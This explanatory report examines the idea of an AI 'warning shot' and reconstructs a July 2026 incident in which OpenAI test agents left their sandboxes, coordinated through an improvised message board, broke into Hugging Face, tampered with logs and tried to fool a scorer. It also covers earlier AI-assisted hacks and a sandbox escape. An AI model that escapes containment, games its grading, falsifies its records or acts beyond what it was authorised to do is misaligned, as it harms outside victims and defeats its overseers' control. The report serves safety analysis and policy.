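# Red teams, disclosure duties and sandboxing as responses to AI warning shots

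## What counts as a warning shot in AI?

In writing on AI safety, a warning shot is, roughly, an AI system's failure that alerts people to a larger danger while they can still do something about it. What counts as one became a pressing question in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a "warning shot" for the company and the world. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, dismissed it as mostly publicity.

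An *AI agent* is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. An example is a system that, when told to fix a bug, reads the code, edits it, runs it and tries again. This definition excludes a chatbot that drafts an email on request.

Developers usually test agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment whose purpose is to keep whatever runs inside it from reaching other systems. At OpenAI the sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The model chooses an action, say editing a slide deck, and the virtual computer carries it out, under restrictions on what code can run and whether the effects can reach the outside world. (The "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try out products under relaxed rules, is a different thing.)

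A *red team* is a group of people, or a set of programs, that attacks a system or provokes its failures so that its makers can fix them. It might spend a week trying to persuade a model to write malware, or leave a password exposed in a sandbox to see whether an agent uses it.

A *disclosure duty* is a legal obligation to report an incident to a regulator, to the people it affected or to the public within a set time. A lot depends on what triggers the duty. Under the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, the duty mostly applies only after harm has occurred, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The paper contrasts this with the World Health Organization's rules on disease, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

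A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but, through luck or late intervention, did not. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) shows that other security-critical sectors already count precursors to harm as incidents. The OECD's definition of an AI incident also includes them, since it covers events that "could plausibly" lead to harm. The paper objects to that wording because the staff on duty may not know what an event could plausibly lead to, especially if it involves a water system and nobody on call knows about water systems. The problem is worse for warning shots, because someone has to judge what some later and larger event might do, rather than what this one almost did.

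### The rival definitions

In the loosest usage, a warning shot is any AI-caused event that makes people worry. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer from a volunteer-supported education project, gives both this broad sense and a narrow one that requires disastrous consequences such as mass death. An AI system that tries to break out of its safeguards and is caught before it does any harm, the explainer's own example, is a warning shot only in the broad sense.

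The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, uses the term narrowly. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. It calls anything milder a "warning sign", a term broad enough to include an exceptionally persuasive book. It also notes that people sometimes use the two terms as synonyms.

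One of its examples of that looser habit comes from March 2020, when the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked readers of LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum which warning-shot scenarios were most plausible. His definition is loose about harm but very strict about reaction. The event has to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as government officials and AI researchers, who had been sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. His illustration was an AI, about as clever as a very clever politician, that tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea.

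Kokotajlo doubted that anything like this would happen. He saw only a narrow band of ability between systems too weak to frighten anyone and systems too capable to fail, and he expected a system inside that band to realise this and wait. One respondent objected that the standard was too high, since even COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics, and expected a series of lesser scandals instead, with AI employees embezzling money and AI assistants threatening their users. Kokotajlo agreed that a series of small events that slowly convinced most sceptics would do just as well and was much more likely. By the end, the two had traced most of their disagreement to whether a warning shot must convince 50% of the sceptics or only 10%.

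A later LessWrong post based the test on policymakers instead, calling a warning shot "convincing" if more than half of them want to stop AI development afterwards. Its author was pessimistic about the prospects of one, partly because of a forecasting study linked to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The AI sceptics in that study put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise that figure to 0.25% if escalating AI disasters killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. People may be poor judges of how they would react to something so terrible. But if these sceptics were right about themselves, and typical, 100,000 deaths would not count as a warning shot under Kokotajlo's definition, which seems strange.

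Others on the same forums left the audience out of their definitions and required obvious, real-world harm from a model already in use, which excludes anything researchers see only in the laboratory. The likelihood of a warning shot then depends heavily on how much harm the definition requires. One participant gave a 95% chance to minor incidents that mostly reduce trust, 60% to a major incident with heavy damage, and 20% to a failed attempt at taking over the world. These estimates assumed gradual progress, and that nobody had solved the underlying problem by the time systems could do that much damage.

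The disaster sense also appears in academic work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to model the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad intellectual abilities of a person. It treats a warning shot as a limited disaster, well short of extinction, that people hope will serve as a "Chernobyl moment". In the model, competitors may conclude from such a disaster that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, yet race on because the winner still takes nearly everything. They slow down only when something changes what they stand to gain or lose, such as new liability rules. The model is simplified, and real companies may behave differently. Still, it shows a gap in any definition that depends on whether an event changes minds, since people can change their minds and carry on as before.

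### Is a warning shot something anyone can observe?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the whole vocabulary is confused. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". On this view, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a shot, so a sceptic can always describe the event as a minor bug that somebody has since patched. A person who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot therefore hasn't specified what evidence would convince them.

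Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users. Gwern argues that an early attempt at something dangerous will look incompetent, and therefore funny, like a small child's death threats. People made songs and memes about Sydney. Microsoft patched the chatbot, everyone got used to its behaviour, and the next such incident was no longer news. Gwern connects this to what researchers of industrial accidents call the normalisation of deviance, in which a fault occurs without disaster and the people in charge infer that it must be tolerable. Investigators later find many warnings that nobody had treated as warnings at the time.

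A reader replied that the term is usually used differently in this context. The shot can be a real disaster, with large and undeniable harm on the scale of a successful terrorist attack, and the warning is about existential harm. That seems right about usage, and it answers the claim that nothing bad happens by definition. It is a weaker answer to the rest of the objection, as the reader more or less admitted. If a hacker group used a rogue AI to do a trillion dollars of damage, the public might take it as a warning about terrorism or computer security and draw no lesson about AI. Some have already read the July 2026 incident this way. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) described it as a warning to the people who defend hospitals and utilities from intruders, whereas OpenAI took it as evidence about agents that evade control. In *Hugging Face and the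 pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins saw no such warning and attributed the incident to agents that OpenAI had not properly restricted.

The circularity objection holds against definitions like Kokotajlo's, where the test is whether people are convinced. It is much weaker against a definition based on what the event demonstrates. People can observe that an agent left its sandbox or used a password nobody had given it. They have to infer that this reveals a larger danger, as Gwern says, but they can argue for or against that inference with evidence, and they can be wrong about it.

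### Warning shots and fire alarms

People often confuse the warning shot with the older idea of a fire alarm, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). The essay starts from an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968, in which students completed a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even once they were coughing. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those who sat with two actors feigning indifference. Each person was trying to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw other people looking calm.

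On Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm breaks this deadlock by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by getting up to leave. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not recall a single alarm that had turned out to be a real fire. He argued that no event would ever create such common knowledge about the arrival of AGI, because the smoke "is always going to be arguable". Some people had said that victory at the board game Go would come shortly before the end. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo won, anyone could still say that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

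A fire alarm gives people permission to act. In Yudkowsky's essay it concerns how near AGI is, and it need not involve a failure. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as the typical warning shot, while its typical fire alarm is a milestone that everyone has agreed in advance to treat as the signal. No such agreement has ever existed. An event can easily be a warning shot without being a fire alarm, if it is good evidence of danger but everyone who sees it is still checking how others react. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay added that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them in it from childhood, which suggests that the response may depend on rehearsal as much as on the signal.

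### Evidence, harm and reaction

Most of the confusion comes from using the term "warning shot" for three separate facts: what an event shows about AI systems, how much harm it did, and how people reacted to it. Each can vary independently of the others.

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to order supplies under a spending cap. One night the agent reaches the cap, finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, raises its own limit and deletes the log entries that record the change. In the morning a pharmacist notices a double delivery of saline. The supplier takes back the extra crates, an engineer locks the folder, and a trade newsletter publishes a paragraph about the incident, which worries a few readers.

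In another version of this scenario, everything is the same up to the pharmacist's discovery, but then a national broadcaster picks up the story. Within a month, most of the officials and researchers who used to dismiss AI risk have changed their minds, and most policymakers want AI development to stop.

| Definition | Newsletter version | Broadcaster version |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI-caused event that inspires concern (broad sense in AISafety.info) | Passes | Passes |
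| Changes the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics (Kokotajlo) | Fails | Passes |
| More than half of policymakers want to stop AI development (LessWrong post) | Fails | Passes |
| A global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones (EA Forum) | Fails | Fails |

Two verdicts differ between the columns, although the agent did the same things on the same night and the only loss was some saline. The harm could also vary while the agent's behavior stayed the same. If the duplicate order had used up the budget for a scarce drug and patients had died, the event would be far more serious, but it would provide the same evidence that the agent will take a password and cover its tracks when a limit gets in its way.

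How people react to a warning shot depends on many things besides the event. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, even calls warning-shot moments "engineered, human creations" whose success depends on the story and who tells it. The reaction also depends on the audience. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question which warning shots would matter to which decision makers.

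From here on, a warning shot means *an AI failure that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act on it*. Both versions of the hospital case count, and so would a version with deaths. The system can be on the market or under test. A persuasive book does not count, because nothing failed, and neither does a near miss that reveals no larger danger.

The definition leaves out how people react because that is what this report examines. If an event counted as a warning shot only when people responded strongly, nobody could ask whether they had ignored one, or had responded strongly but badly. The definition also sets no minimum level of harm, because acting is easiest before much harm has been done. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes that case about the July incident, which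 did limited damage.

This definition leaves two judgements open. The first is whether time remains, which is a contested forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July incident, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that it "might be the last one we get". The second is the inference that Gwern complained about, which the word "reveals" still involves. Anyone who calls an event a warning shot in this sense has to say which larger danger they mean and what in the event is evidence for it.

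## What happened in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside review. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a detailed reconstruction later that month. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day and described what the reviewers had learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. The reviewers came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the review.

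The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to build a working attack. To prove that the attack worked, the agent must submit a "flag", a string of data it should only be able to read after breaking in. OpenAI uses the test to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it switches off the filters that normally stop people from using its models for hacking.

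The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Agents got the software packages they needed through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. Many agents shared the same Artifactory login.

### Early signs, May to July

The trouble started in training, well before the July tests. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying, and attempted to make Artifactory fetch the documents. That failed, but the attempt left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which was missing a file of protein data, left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. The shared login already let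 them write files, so they did not have to hack anything.

On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly using information from this improvised message board. The same day, agents in a separate piece of OpenAI research found six login tokens for other people's Hugging Face accounts exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, which came more than six weeks later.

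Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did in response.

A month later, on 26 June, agents on an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. This looks the worst of all the early signs in hindsight, because the responders had understood much of what was going on.

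The run continued until the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory out late on 4 July. On 5 July investigators found an administrator account that no employee had created, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A clean replacement was running by the early hours of 6 July. OpenAI also removed the shared login from new work and blocked the flaws it had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response did not yet know that the message board existed, or see why it mattered. Responders had identified it on 27 June, so the finding seems not to have reached those leaders.

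OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when the replacement service had been running for just under 47 hours.

Wiping the server deleted the messages, but the models had also changed, and the wipe could not remove anything they had learned from having those messages. OpenAI notes that the research agents behind the new message board had been in training while the old board and the old route to the internet were available.

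### The intrusion, 8 to 13 July

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposedly isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, with its filters for cyberattacks switched off.

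The main message board began on the evening of 8 July. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By Wijk and colleagues' count, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with a large budget left for its task sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the rest, sometimes after other agents pressed them to. The agents also developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

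On 9 July agents took over a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for later operations. The customer had left it open to anyone on the internet, according to a statement by Modal's chief technology officer that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, and the agents never got into Modal's own platform. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

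The break-in started early on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal some of its secrets. That afternoon an agent ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single worker process to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours took part in the break-in.

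Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs, dated 9 to 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), reproduces the company's summary of them. The count starts two days before the break-in because it includes the preparations at Modal. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported from the same reconstruction. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions on 11 July, about 44% of the total.

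Then, at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that the outside investigators classed as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. The investigators do not know why. They suspect that some external process killed the agents, since none had discussed running out of budget together. The remaining agents went on to copy source code, but the attack was already much weaker when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Hugging Face's defenders deserve credit for catching it, but it's unclear how much further the agents would have got if the coordinators had kept running.

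### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried it out but not which model the system used. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly downloadable model with no restrictions. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

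At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about strange activity around Artifactory. Agents had again gained administrator access, this time using keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own storage.

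Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected any of this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stashed on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was still covering the breach without a known culprit. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

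| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees the message board and disallowed internet access (around 26 May) | Break-in at Hugging Face begins (11 July) | About 46 days |
| Scanning alert; staff let the run continue (27 June) | Break-in begins (11 July) | 14 days |
| Cyber tests resume (7 July) | Agents reach the internet again (8 July) | 1 day |
| Agents reach the internet again (8 July) | OpenAI's next alert (19 July) | 11 days |
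| Break-in begins (11 July) | Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | 5 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | OpenAI makes the link (20 July) | 4 days |
| OpenAI makes the link (20 July) | OpenAI's public statement (21 July) | 1 day |

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew what had happened. The long delays came earlier, when it had pieces of information but had not connected them. Hugging Face's disclosure probably helped OpenAI make the connection sooner, but OpenAI might well have made it anyway, because the stolen credentials would have led its responders to Hugging Face.

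### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's explanation starts with *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. During training, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks, and the process strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, including cheating.

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training logs and found agents probing their surroundings for ways to complete tasks. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library by comparing its own version's outputs with those of a hidden original. The agent found a gap in the set-up, reached the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI also found that such probing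 became more common during a training run that fed into the research model.

Tasks that no model has ever solved made things worse. They make up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

A task that no model has solved may be too hard for current models rather than impossible. But the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. If they are right, models must have earned credit for at least 70 or so of these tasks by some other route.

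OpenAI let some agents do far more reasoning than it allows customers, to measure the most the models could do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board. An agent with an unsolvable task tends to use all the time it has, so the 93% figure may partly reflect how long those agents ran, not only how difficult their tasks were.

Collaboration also played a part. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official messaging tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about flat, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

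OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of these factors. That is a fair description of the attack on Hugging Face, which required many conditions to occur together, but it is less convincing for the underlying behaviour. OpenAI reports that agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and that both the probing and the serious kind of message-sharing had been increasing in training.

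### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' chains of thought, disagree. A chain of thought is the text a model produces as it works through a problem. It is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but much better evidence of motive than a server log.

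On their reading, the agents mainly wanted to fool the scorer, the program that would mark their work, rather than steal solutions. Agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours; Greenblatt (2026) later put it at four. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents worked on replacing the target software with easier versions, tampering with their own logs, or interfering with the marking itself. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, as a search for clues about how the scorer worked.

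The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions and records were for about 30%. These numbers came from an AI classifier that the investigators had no time to check carefully, and the two motives overlap, so the exact split deserves little weight. The greater interest in the scorer also fits the order of events, since the agents could produce the flags well before they attacked Hugging Face.

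The agents broke into a company to get past a check they believed the scorer ran on their transcripts. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so an agent could have handed in its flag and got full marks.

The agents did this even though they often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. Each had been told to use only the intended weakness. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. A few agents held back: one concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, while another kept using its stolen credentials but avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines. The investigators found that such hesitation very rarely changed what the agents did.

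Some agents also falsified their own logs. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators examined, contained actions that an agent had disguised as something else. All the cases they found were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

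### The limits of the outside review

OpenAI set the dates for the review, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

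The investigators did not examine the signs in May, the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. Their questions also did not cover the decision of 27 June, though it fell within the period they investigated, so the only account of it is OpenAI's.

The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to give most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found the model careless at times and too ready to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

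METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that, apart from the places they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

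### The damage, and what is still unknown

Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live site, took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's source code with a misleading description, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

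The harm to anyone else was small. The only customer content the agents accessed, according to the summary that Schneier reproduced, was five datasets that seem to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

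OpenAI has not named the other company, called "Organization 1" in its report, whose service the agents used to store files. Citing intellectual property, it withheld details of how it trained and used the research model, as well as some figures on the scale of the tests. It also has not explained why the on-call staff thought the run in June could continue. The outside review did not cover whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

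Other companies have confirmed parts of OpenAI's account. Hugging Face's logs confirm the intrusion, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that JFrog had published eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory and credited OpenAI. The evidence for the events of May and June, the causes in training and the attack of 19 July comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the behaviour. It reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in normal use, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary. The outside investigators did not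 test OpenAI's claim, though they thought the missing cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Applied crudely to the 700 attackers, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, perhaps too few to sustain a joint attack.

OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI built that system after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the people who responded to the alert let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

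## Why did this incident register when earlier ones did not?

Three earlier AI incidents became public between November 2025 and April 2026. Hackers had used AI to run most of an espionage campaign, attackers with AI tools had stolen hundreds of millions of Mexican records, and a model had got out of a sandbox at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Politicians soon lost interest in the first and barely noticed the other two, but they reacted quickly to the July hack. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had called in its chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its data. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* treats this contrast as the real puzzle, since little about the July hack was new.

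### Three earlier warnings

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful.

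Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. People also made the final decision on which data to steal. Claude sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

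The story made front pages. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) called the case "consequential" because the hackers had achieved so much with a commercial American model despite strong safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported that the committee had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, the head of the company's Frontier Red Team, appeared instead at the hearing on 17 December, which also covered quantum computing and the cloud. He suggested faster testing of models for national security risks and a channel for developers to share threat intelligence. But nobody proposed concrete legislation, according to LaCasse in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. By the new year, attention in Washington had shifted to other issues.

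The Mexican breaches ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, announced them on 24 February and said they should "serve as a wake-up call", according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine agencies, including the tax and election authorities, and stole records that included those of domestic violence victims. Live Science describes a small group of attackers, while VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* describes a single attacker.

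In May Dragos, another security company, reported a more worrying detail about a related breach at a water utility. The attackers had not planned to target the machinery that runs the water system, but Claude identified it as a valuable target on its own and planned a route to it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* calls the Mexican case the biggest warning before July and criticizes the fact that hardly anyone covered it. Anthropic never published a dedicated report on it, as it did for GTG-1002.

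Anthropic described the third event in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, its 244-page report on a new model's abilities and risks, published on 7 April 2026. In one test, staff told an early version of the model to get around its sandbox's network restrictions and contact a researcher. The researcher learned that it had succeeded from an unexpected email, while eating a sandwich in a park. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which, Futurism noted, nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic did not consider this a full escape from containment because the model never reached the company's internal systems or its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

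Officials reacted to Mythos, but mostly to its power. A person who attended a closed briefing for members of Congress told CyberScoop that both parties were focused on preserving America's advantage in AI. *Incident 1613* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI failures, covers the escape, but the editors created it only on 30 July, 114 days after Anthropic's disclosure and nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

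### What was different in July?

| | GTG-1002 | Mexican breaches | Mythos escape | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | Anthropic, in a dedicated report | A security company | Anthropic, inside a long document | The victim, then OpenAI |
| Did a person order the break-in? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a test | No |
| Outside victims | A handful, unnamed | Nine government agencies | None | Hugging Face, mainly |
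| Harm to outsiders | Espionage | Hundreds of millions of records stolen | None known | Small |

The amount of harm explains very little. The Mexican breaches did far more damage to outsiders than the July attack but drew much less response. American politicians may care less about Mexican victims, but that can't be the only reason, because attention also faded after GTG-1002, a Chinese operation that used an American product.

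*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that presentation mattered most. In July the developers themselves stressed that the incident was serious, whereas a little-known company announced the Mexican breaches and the Mythos escape appeared deep in a technical document. This explanation fits those two cases well but GTG-1002 badly, since Anthropic gave that campaign its own report and plenty of publicity. An announcement by the developer may help a great deal, but it evidently isn't enough.

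Hugging Face, the victim, spoke first, and the public then had five days to wonder whose AI had broken in. None of the earlier incidents had that suspense, which helps explain why this one drew more attention. A recognizable victim is not enough on its own, as shown by the breach of Mexico's tax authority, which drew less attention.

The most plausible single explanation is that nobody ordered the attack. Officials could treat GTG-1002 as Chinese espionage and the Mexican breaches as crime, and they already have agencies and routines for both. An attack that no person wanted is harder to fit into either category. Mythos also acted partly on its own initiative, but its testers had told it to escape, and no outsider was harmed. Technical autonomy alone doesn't seem to attract much attention. On 1 July the security company Sysdig reported a ransomware operation, JadePuffer, in which AI appeared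 to have run the whole attack, and the news hardly spread beyond specialist outlets.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three similar incidents, and Meta revealed another case on 6 August. Congress and the attorneys general sent their letters in the middle of this run of disclosures, so the other incidents may have helped prompt them. The July attack was also more technically impressive, because OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown flaw. With four main cases and at least five differences between them, nobody can isolate why this one drew more attention.

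### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have asked the same question about oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three mostly separate streams: problems people have noticed, proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes likely when the three come together, which Kingdon calls a policy window. Windows close quickly, so advocates without a proposal ready tend to miss them. Kingdon also thought that a crisis seldom moves an issue up the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm an existing worry or coincide with similar crises.

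Kingdon's account fits the contrast between December and July fairly well. In December, members of Congress had a problem but no bill. In July, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Mother Jones that leading members of Congress had floated a bill on this type of incident two days after OpenAI's announcement. People rarely draft a bill from scratch in two days, so some of the work had probably been done earlier. The earlier incidents may also have created the worry that Kingdon thought a crisis needs to build on. If so, they had more effect than the lack of immediate reaction suggests.

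Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or community. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time. The July incident fits this definition well. The Mexican breaches fit it less well because the news came out in stages, with an announcement in February, a full report in April and the discovery about the water utility in May.

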